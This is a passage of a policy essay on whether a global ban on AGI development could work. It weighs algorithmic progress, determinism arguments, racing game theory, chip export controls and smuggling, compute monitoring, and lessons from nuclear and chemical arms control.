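Carlsmith suggests that governments could respond by lowering the legal limit on training compute as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10²³ after four years to exclude the same capabilities. After eleven years it would have to be 10²⁰, which a single H100 can perform in three days. If methods improved 10-fold each year, the limit would have to fall that far in five years. Carlsmith thinks a large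 coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous development for at least a few years, and possibly for much longer. He considers algorithmic progress a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a pause of several decades.

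## Whether someone will always want to build it

Taken literally, Premise 3 is true today, as Goertzel and the frontier companies show. But the argument for futility only works if someone would still want to build AGI after governments had banned it and most experts had called it dangerous, and could also pay for it. Many enthusiasts have no chips, and the states and companies that do have a lot to lose by defying a ban.

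### Technological determinism

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the best-known disputes about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, rather than about material facts.

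Besides the aluminium process, Barnett and colleagues cite the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed patent papers on the same day in 1876, and the jet engine, which a Briton and a German developed separately in the 1930s. They also estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. These cases suggest that inventions rarely depend on one inventor, so persuading a single company to stop would not prevent AGI. They are weaker evidence about whether a ban would work, because nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray.

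Allan Dafoe, who studied determinism as an academic before he joined Google DeepMind, gave a more careful theory on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025. Historians who look closely at one invention find people arguing and changing their minds, while those who look at centuries find trends that nobody seems to control. Dafoe thinks both are right. He argues that a community can ignore a new technology for as long as it likes, unless a rival gains economic or military strength by adopting it, in which case the community must adopt it too or lose out.

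His main example is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Over roughly 200 years, Japan lost the skill. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon to demand trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom.

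Japan gave up guns for far longer than most proposed pauses on AI would last, but only because no stronger power interfered. Dafoe's theory therefore predicts that a country will struggle to forgo AGI alone when its rivals gain from it, but not that rivals who have agreed to hold back, and can check on one another, will build it anyway. In a related objection to Mechanize's essay, Kulveit argues that humanity could become better at acting together. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot, though the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics.

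Competition also rewards only technologies that work. *Technological Change and the International System* argues that leaders adopt foreign technology faster when competition makes them feel vulnerable, but these leaders can see what the technology does for its owners. A country whose AGI escaped its control would gain nothing. Leaders might still build AGI if they expected to control it, since, as Dafoe points out, people act in anticipation of competition rather than waiting to lose a war.

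### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a precise, long-run version of determinism. His *technological completion conjecture* is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which parts fill first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

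People who call AGI inevitable often drop the condition about continued effort, as Barnett and colleagues do. Bostrom allows that research might stop. He also allows that the conjecture might be false, because some technologies may be too difficult ever to develop, or because people might never develop one that they could have. A ban on AGI that held forever would be an exception of the second kind.

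However, the condition is less reassuring than it first seems, because it concerns research in general. If governments banned only AGI research, work on chips, mathematics and the brain would continue. Bostrom expects such general progress to make a neglected technology easy enough to develop with a tiny effort. This is the long-run version of the falling costs in Premise 2.

The conjecture also includes no timeline. Bostrom accepts that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all. He gives some reason to think AGI will arrive eventually, but none to think it will arrive before researchers know how to control it.

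### The unilateralist's curse

A third argument relies on the number of actors. Suppose that 100 actors could each build AGI, and that each independently has a 1% chance of going ahead in any given year. The chance that all of them hold back for a year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63% in one year and almost 100% over ten.

None of the 100 needs to be malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all care only about the common good, and any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because everyone makes mistakes in estimating the harm and whoever underestimates it most acts first. The larger the group, the larger the biggest mistake is likely to be. The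 EA Forum gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* is more favourable to people who act alone, but a larger group is still more likely to include someone who acts, whether the step does good or harm.

The result depends heavily on how many actors there are and how likely each one is to go ahead:

| Actors able to build AGI | Yearly chance for each | Chance that at least one goes ahead in a year | In ten years |
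|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99% |
| 12 | 1% | 11% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |

Only about a dozen companies can train a frontier model, so the figure of 100 is far too high for now. It may be too low later if costs fall, so this argument for Premise 3 relies on Premise 2. The 1% is also a guess. Several of the dozen are openly trying to build AGI today, and nobody has measured how many would continue under a ban with serious penalties. An actor that goes ahead also has to finish before anyone stops it, which is the subject of Premise 4.

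The calculation also assumes that actors decide independently. Real actors don't, because they read the same research, face similar laws and would all hear about a serious accident. Suppose that nobody would go ahead in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, opinion shifts and each actor has a 10% chance of going ahead. Each actor's average is still 1% a year, but the chance that at least one of the 100 goes ahead in a given year falls from 63% to about 10%. In the tenth year, though, about ten of them would go ahead.

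The EA Forum's suggested remedies for the unilateralist's curse are to decide as a group, discuss the matter before acting, or defer to others' views. Each makes decisions less independent. A global regime would do this deliberately, and its penalties would also make each actor less likely to go ahead. But it would have much less effect on people who reject its authority, and if AGI has become cheap to build, one such person may be enough for it to be built.

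### The race between states

The United States and China are the actors best able to ignore a ban. People often describe their rivalry as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. In such a game, neither government could trust the other to keep an agreement without enforcement.

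Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be less destructive. In his example, a government believes the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the government should rush too, since finishing first lowers the risk and gives it more influence over the world that follows. But if the rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may outweigh the benefit of leading the world.

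Whether it is worth it depends on how much the government dislikes the idea of its rival leading. For illustration, let extinction be worth 0, survival under the government's own leadership 1, and survival under the rival's leadership 0.5. If neither side rushes, they share leadership, which is worth 0.75. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The government's expected results are then:

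| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Government rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | average of 0.50 and 0.20 = 0.35 |

The government does best by doing whatever its rival does, whether that is waiting or rushing. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both sides would rather both wait than both rush, but each needs to trust the other to wait.

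With these values, the government should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to wait. Suppose it first puts the chance at 60%, but its advisers then persuade it that the rival always cheats. It rushes, the rival notices and rushes as well, and the advisers appear to have been right. Carlsmith warns that predictions of defection can be self-fulfilling in this way. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, published by Technology and Society in 2026, quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen on the same danger. They say that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences even if technology does not drive history.

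However, the stag hunt is fragile. If the government thinks a world led by its rival would be no better than extinction, shared leadership is worth only 0.5. The government then scores 0.45 if both sides wait and still scores 0.50 if it rushes alone, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The stag hunt also requires that waiting make AI much safer. With the values in the table, the government should join its rival in waiting only if that brings the risk of extinction below a third, so if safety researchers used the pause badly, both sides would have a reason to break it.

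Grace found the same pattern in 2022 with a simpler game. A player gives up 1 unit to build AI and takes 10 from a rival who has not built it, but any building may cause a disaster in which everyone loses 10. Players should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, they should copy each other. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. In another of her models, a player facing a determined racer should still put everything into safety, because half of that work also makes the racer's AI safer. She thinks these models are probably not very good, but better than the intuition that a race is always worth joining.

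This doesn't mean that one side should stop while the other races. In the comments on Sharpe's essay, Carl Shulman argued that an American pause without an agreement would narrow the American lead and leave less time for caution when it mattered most. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might slow down too, either because it felt less hurried or because its developers copy American models and smuggle American chips. Shulman partly agreed about copying but still expected the gap to close.

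### Governments and companies that doubt the danger

Carlsmith notes that an actor who does not believe in the danger fits neither game. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 1%, no matter who builds superintelligence or how quickly. With the same values as before, if the rival waits, the government scores 0.99 by rushing and 0.74 by waiting. If the rival rushes, it scores 0.74 by rushing and 0.50 by waiting. It scores 0.74 whether both sides wait or both rush, so an agreement would gain it nothing and would delay the benefits of AI. It would refuse to sign even a treaty that nobody could break. A rival who believes in the danger would then have good reason to rush as well.

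Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, thinks AI companies race for this sort of reason. He argued in the same discussion that extinction would kill a company's own staff and investors too, and that the benefits of AI would be widely shared. In his view, each company therefore already weighs most of the costs and benefits, and companies choose different speeds because they disagree about the facts. He probably understates how much money and power the winner would keep. But if he is right, Premise 3 depends on what people believe about the risk, and evidence could change those beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with his essay's claim that choices make no difference, unless someone capable of building AGI will always remain unconvinced.

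Grace is more hopeful about persuasion. She says that if building AI would be a disaster for whoever builds it, avoiding it is like not eating sand, which the whole world does without a treaty, and people need only understand the situation. But few people are that pessimistic. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. At those odds, a player in her simple game would still do better to build AI, whatever the other player did. A more realistic game would count extinction as a far greater loss than the 10 units in hers, and then even a 5% chance could be enough to make waiting sensible.

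### How often people have held back

Grace argues, against determinists, that people leave valuable technologies undeveloped all the time. She lists technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans, though she says she is guessing at their economic value. She also lists vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She observes that countries with quite different cultures arrived at similar restrictions in many of these fields.

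She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay came from neglect rather than deliberate restraint, but it still shows that a discovery of enormous value can go undeveloped for a decade because nobody is motivated enough to pursue it.

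Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, and says many need much more investigation. Such cases are easy to miss, because a machine that nobody built leaves little evidence. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* quotes the historian Thomas Misa, who says people see only the technologies that won and wrongly assume there was no other path. Even when records survive, historians may conclude that a project was never feasible when its sponsors had in fact feared the risks.

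Maas also doubts that civilisations converge as neatly as Barnett and colleagues suggest when they compare the Aztecs with the Spanish. In *No True Scotland*, he argues that if historians count only societies with cities, monuments and armies as civilisations, they will find that all civilisations developed them. Much of what other societies built has also disappeared. In the second century, for example, the Kushans built wooden towers more than 120 metres high near modern Peshawar, but lightning burned them down, and nobody now knows exactly what they looked like.

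Robert Heilbroner, an economic historian, gave a reason to discount such old cases. He thought technology followed a more predictable path once capitalism began to guide it. Maas answers that there was no sharp break between premodern and modern societies, and that scholars still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Heilbroner's point seems stronger for AGI, since the likely builders are companies and states under intense modern competition.

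These lists also cannot give a success rate for restraint, because they leave out the technologies that people developed despite serious efforts to prevent it. Barnett and colleagues give a few examples of failed controls, including those on the printing press and on the industrial machinery whose export Britain banned in the early nineteenth century. But those controls came after the invention and tried to stop its spread, so they are better evidence for Premise 1.

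Barnett and colleagues reply more convincingly that many cases of restraint reflect weak demand. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did nearly the same job, and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are the fairer comparison, because nothing else could replace them and several countries built them despite international pressure. AGI would be useful in almost every kind of work, and its owner might benefit within months. AI also makes money at every stage of its development, whereas governments that abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft lost nothing they were already using.

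This reply weakens most of the cases on Grace's list, though not her point that AI which destroys its owner is worthless to them. Demand for AI is also broader than demand for AGI, so a regime that allowed medical research, programming tools and other limited uses would leave people with less to gain by breaking it. Barnett and colleagues expect that in the long run, systems that replace workers completely will outcompete tools that only help them. If so, the reward for breaking a ban would grow while better methods made breaking it cheaper.

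## Chips and data centres as the point of control

Anyone who breaks a ban on AGI, for money or out of conviction, still needs chips and somewhere to run them. Premise 4 is that no authority could find and stop everyone who tries. Most of the evidence comes from the export controls that the United States has used since 2022 to try to keep the best AI chips out of China. Many of those chips have reached China anyway, but Chinese companies still have only a small fraction of the computing power that American companies have.

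### Who makes AI chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons why governments can regulate computing power more easily than data, methods or finished models. Large training runs use buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect. Governments can block the sale of a chip, but nobody can take back a published idea. Chips can be counted, so an inspector who knows how many a site has and how long they ran can calculate the most training they could have done.

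All of this is practical only because very few companies can make the chips. Production starts with lithography machines, which use light to print the pattern of a circuit on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. TSMC in Taiwan dominates the next step, fabrication, and only Samsung and Intel compete with it to make the most advanced chips. In 2023 the world had fewer than two dozen factories for chips finer than 14 nanometres, and AI chips need the most advanced of these. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

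Chip design is just as concentrated. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites Stanford University figures showing that, at the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips provided 67% of the world's AI computing capacity, Google's 18% and Amazon's 11%. Google's chips are spreading quickly. Broadcom, which helps produce them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

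Most of these chips go to a few American cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more than that.

Volunteers can write their own training software, but they can't make chips such as the H100. They have to buy, rent or borrow chips that came from a handful of factories, and governments can intervene at any point between the factory and the volunteer.

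### What the export controls bar

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Because the rules define a restricted chip by its performance, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips, until the department tightened the limits a year later. The controls also cover many foreign products made with American technology, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China.

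American policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let China buy the H200, an H100 with more memory. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimated that the resulting rule could let up to a million chips into China, with a combined computing power about four times that of the chips China's own factories could produce that year. Within weeks the administration also put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips and let TSMC ship American chipmaking tools to its plants in China. CEPA's *US Chips and China* describes this mixture of policies as confusing.

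The United States tightened its chip export controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that the exporter knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Commerce Department was rushing to appear strict after news reports that it had ignored smuggling.

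The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it in the department's unit of chip performance, and it is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5. The rule also counts linked data centres as one, so a customer can't stay under the threshold by splitting a job between them.

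### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power. The lower figure is fairly well supported, because indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, but the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

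Other evidence of smuggling is weaker. In a CNAS (2025) study, researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and estimated that sellers had around 100,000 H100s in stock at the end of 2024. They called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

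American prosecutors in Los Angeles, Tampa and Houston announced smuggling cases in the second half of 2025. By December 2026 there were five cases with 14 defendants, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The prosecutors describe front companies, shipments through third countries and attempts to deceive inspectors. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers and say 74 of them reached China.

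One of the American cases involves Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server manufacturer. New York prosecutors charged him and a former Super Micro manager in March 2026 and later added a third defendant, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant. A Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty in November and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask.

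In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the company's inspectors were deceived in August 2025, seven months before anyone was charged. A frontier training run takes about three months, so enforcement this slow might punish a secret project but would not stop it. The quantities are also large enough to matter. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 30,000 H100s, and even the low estimate is nearly ten times that.

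However, these smugglers were supplying China, which does not accept the American ban. Once the chips arrived, buyers could install them in ordinary data centres without hiding them from the Chinese government. Under a global regime that included China, an illegal project would also have to hide from its own government's inspectors, unless that government was cheating.

### China's own chips

Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and ruins more chips, though they have become better at it. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says China's several hundred older machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end processors in 2026, and recommends that the United States and its allies stop China from buying and upgrading more of them.

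The processors are of little use without memory. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these figures put Nvidia's output at about 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 while Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, which would leave Nvidia about 100 times ahead. David Feith, in a paper on the Hudson Institute's website, cites a higher estimate for Huawei, that it will produce 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He adds that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that the shortage of advanced chips is their main constraint.

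Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. In November 2026 Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the United States.

Horinger could still train a powerful model. If Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as H100s, it could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, half of what Grok 4 needed. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. China as a whole has far more computing power than Horinger. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates that its analysts made separately. Counting chips, including smuggled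 and rented ones, gave 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and working back from how much AI the country uses gave 2.8 million. The chip shortage limits how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve, but it would not stop a determined Chinese government from completing one training run on the scale of those in 2025.

Critics think the controls make matters worse. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that every new restriction strengthens China's commitment to making its own chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. This is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, because DeepSeek trained that generation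 of models on H800s, which Nvidia had been free to sell to China.

As China's chip industry grows, the United States loses the ability to limit AI development by itself, but a global regime would be less affected. It would have to watch two supply chains instead of one, each with a few enormous factories, and the second would be under a government whose agreement the regime needs anyway. Small groups gain nothing from Huawei's progress unless China sells them chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) even see export controls as helpful to a later agreement, because keeping chips in few countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

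### Finding large data centres

Epoch AI estimated the size of Horinger without visiting it. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a data centre removes with large fans and chillers that are visible from above. Epoch AI used satellite images to work out how much heat this equipment could remove, and from that how much power the site used. It then estimated the number of chips from company statements and what it knew about Huawei's products. A government could also use infrared images, electricity records and customs data.

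These methods are better at finding a large site than at showing what it does. A climate simulation can use as much power as AI training, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that analyses network traffic and chip activity as well as power use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre's operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

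Small sites are much harder to find. 5,000 H100s, with their servers and cooling, would use about 7 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory. China's underground Bitcoin miners kept more than a gigawatt running at scattered sites. Since several sites can now train one model together, Scher and Thiergart think governments should concentrate on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

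### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would give every advanced chip a number and record who had it, from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could then visit data centres, check the numbers and install cameras to make sure no chips left. Scher and Thiergart say such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access.

A location check does part of this work remotely. A server sends the chip a challenge that can be answered only with the secret key inside that chip, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Guangzhou is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and a reply within 5 milliseconds would show that the chip is not in Guangzhou. A few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million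 over several years. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from another place. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that their AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assessed how close hardware-level measures were to being usable as of April 2026. "Near-term" measures are those that need engineering work but no fundamental research.

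| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Usable now |
| Analysis of trade data | Usable now |
| Power monitoring to find large sites | Usable now |
| Power monitoring, with other signals, to identify AI training | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Location checks built into tamper-resistant hardware | Needs research and development |
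| Meters on chips that count operations | Needs research and development |
| Remote off-switches | Needs research and development |

The measures at the bottom of the table could take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread, by which time chipmaking may be less concentrated. According to the paper, they would be secure enough if cheating cost companies and criminals more than complying, and if cheating by a government left evidence for inspectors to find. A government laboratory could probably open a chip and alter it, but altering thousands one at a time would be extremely expensive.

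Many chips would already have been sold before any registry began. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, those older chips would make up about 40% of the world's computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But they would still be enough for many frontier training runs, so the registry would have to include them, probably beginning with the largest owners. If an agreement slowed chip sales, the older chips' share would fall more slowly.

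### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller thinks all of this underestimates the task. In the published version of his paper, he argues that AI is something networked computers have done in primitive forms since the 1950s, rather than a separate technology. He examined five proposals for governing AI and concluded that they would require control over devices, networks, data and software. He writes that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". He would rather regulate particular uses of machine learning. In an earlier version, he warned that controls on the whole system would damage free expression and competition, and would concentrate power in ways that could backfire on the people who asked for them.

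*Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project, the research group Mueller founded, applies the objection to a global pause. It argues that every government and every company in the computer industry would have to comply, but the major powers would not trust one another enough to stop or to open their most advanced technology to foreign inspectors. Each would gain by cheating, and if a large state were caught, the others could not force it to comply. A working pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide".

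Regulators only need a workable boundary between AI and other computing, though Mueller is right that there is no natural one. American export rules already separate AI chips from most others by their performance, and nobody needs a licence to take a laptop abroad. Chips from three designers provide 96% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a government could supervise everyone who owns thousands of them and leave nearly all other computer users alone. It would not need to control data, networks or software, because none of these can produce a frontier model without the chips. For the same reason, a pause would need the cooperation only of companies that make AI chips or own a lot of them.

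But this answer works only while frontier training needs a large number of special chips. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a training run that needs 30,000 H100s today would need only 30 in less than seven years. That many fit in four servers, which a university department or a small company could own. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) predicts a shift of this kind, from giant training runs to small, decentralised models that regulators can't easily see. A government that wanted to prevent such training would have to monitor most serious computing, much as Mueller says.

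Ordinary hardware is already enough for small models such as Pluralis-8B, and modifying a large model doesn't take many chips, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. For a model like Kimi K2.5, that is less than three weeks on 100 H100s, well below the threshold in the November rule. Chip controls can limit who trains new frontier models, but they do little to stop people from modifying models that are already public.

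Mueller's political objection is harder to answer. A registry might reveal that China or the United States was cheating, but it could not make either stop, and both have enough chips to continue for years without buying more. The Internet Governance Project's pessimism comes partly from having once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It says the hard part was getting rival states to commit themselves, rather than working out what to do.

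## How well other dual-use technologies have been controlled

Rival states have agreed to controls before. In 1968, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and governments later banned biological weapons, chemical weapons and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. All of these involve *dual-use technologies*, which have both ordinary and dangerous uses, and their history is the best test of Premise 4. How far each case applies to AI depends on which input was scarce, how easily outsiders could see the work, how much people wanted the result, who evaded the controls and how long the controls lasted.

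### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than American leaders expected in the early 1960s. President Kennedy, in *The President's News Conference* (1963), said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the world might have 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25. There are now nine, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa also built a few bombs but dismantled them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND comparison of AI with four earlier technologies, notes that dozens of countries could have acquired nuclear weapons. No country has joined the nine since North Korea's first test in 2006.

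Secrecy did little to control nuclear weapons. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI project's key ideas would leak about as fast as the bomb's did, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. But a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors concentrate on these materials because they can track them.

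Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they may use nuclear energy peacefully, and the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to work towards disarming (Reuters, *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?*, 2026). A 1946 American plan would have gone much further by placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

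Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks controls on technology explain less of this record than people assume. Gas centrifuges separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied about twenty national centrifuge programmes and concluded that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help. A secret plant would also be extremely hard to detect. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with very modest resources. The design stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing improved, so the technical barrier had gone by the end of the 1980s.

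Yet most of these countries, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says they seem satisfied knowing that they could. He attributes their restraint to economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, and to a widespread belief that responsible states do without nuclear weapons. Governments have started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

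The most serious leak came from Pakistan. A. Q. Khan, who helped build the country's centrifuge programme, ran a black market that supplied at least three countries over two decades, according to RUSI's *The nuclear black market*. In 1987 he offered Iran designs and a starter kit of parts for $3 million. Treverton and Arms say the CIA knew of the sale by 1989 but thought it was a one-off. Khan stayed in business for another fourteen years, until American and Italian officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya in October 2003.

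A. Q. Khan's customers had very different results. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges and now has around 60 warheads, though RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) says experts still argue about how much his help mattered. Iran later developed at least ten centrifuge models, but 39 years after its first purchase, and after sanctions, sabotage and air strikes, it has no known bomb. Libya paid at least $100 million towards a plant with 10,000 centrifuges but barely unpacked much of the equipment. According to Kemp, Libya's own institutions could not run the necessary research programme.

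Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute. These controls are also under strain. In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Two months later the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. SIPRI reports that the treaty's members have now failed at three review conferences in a row to agree on a final document.

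### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons need no rare ingredient, and many of the chemicals involved also go into plastics, pesticides and medicines, so inspectors can't simply count a scarce material as they do with uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 member states to declare what they have and admit inspectors. By July 2023, the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, had verified the destruction of all the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared (OPCW, 2023). Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*).

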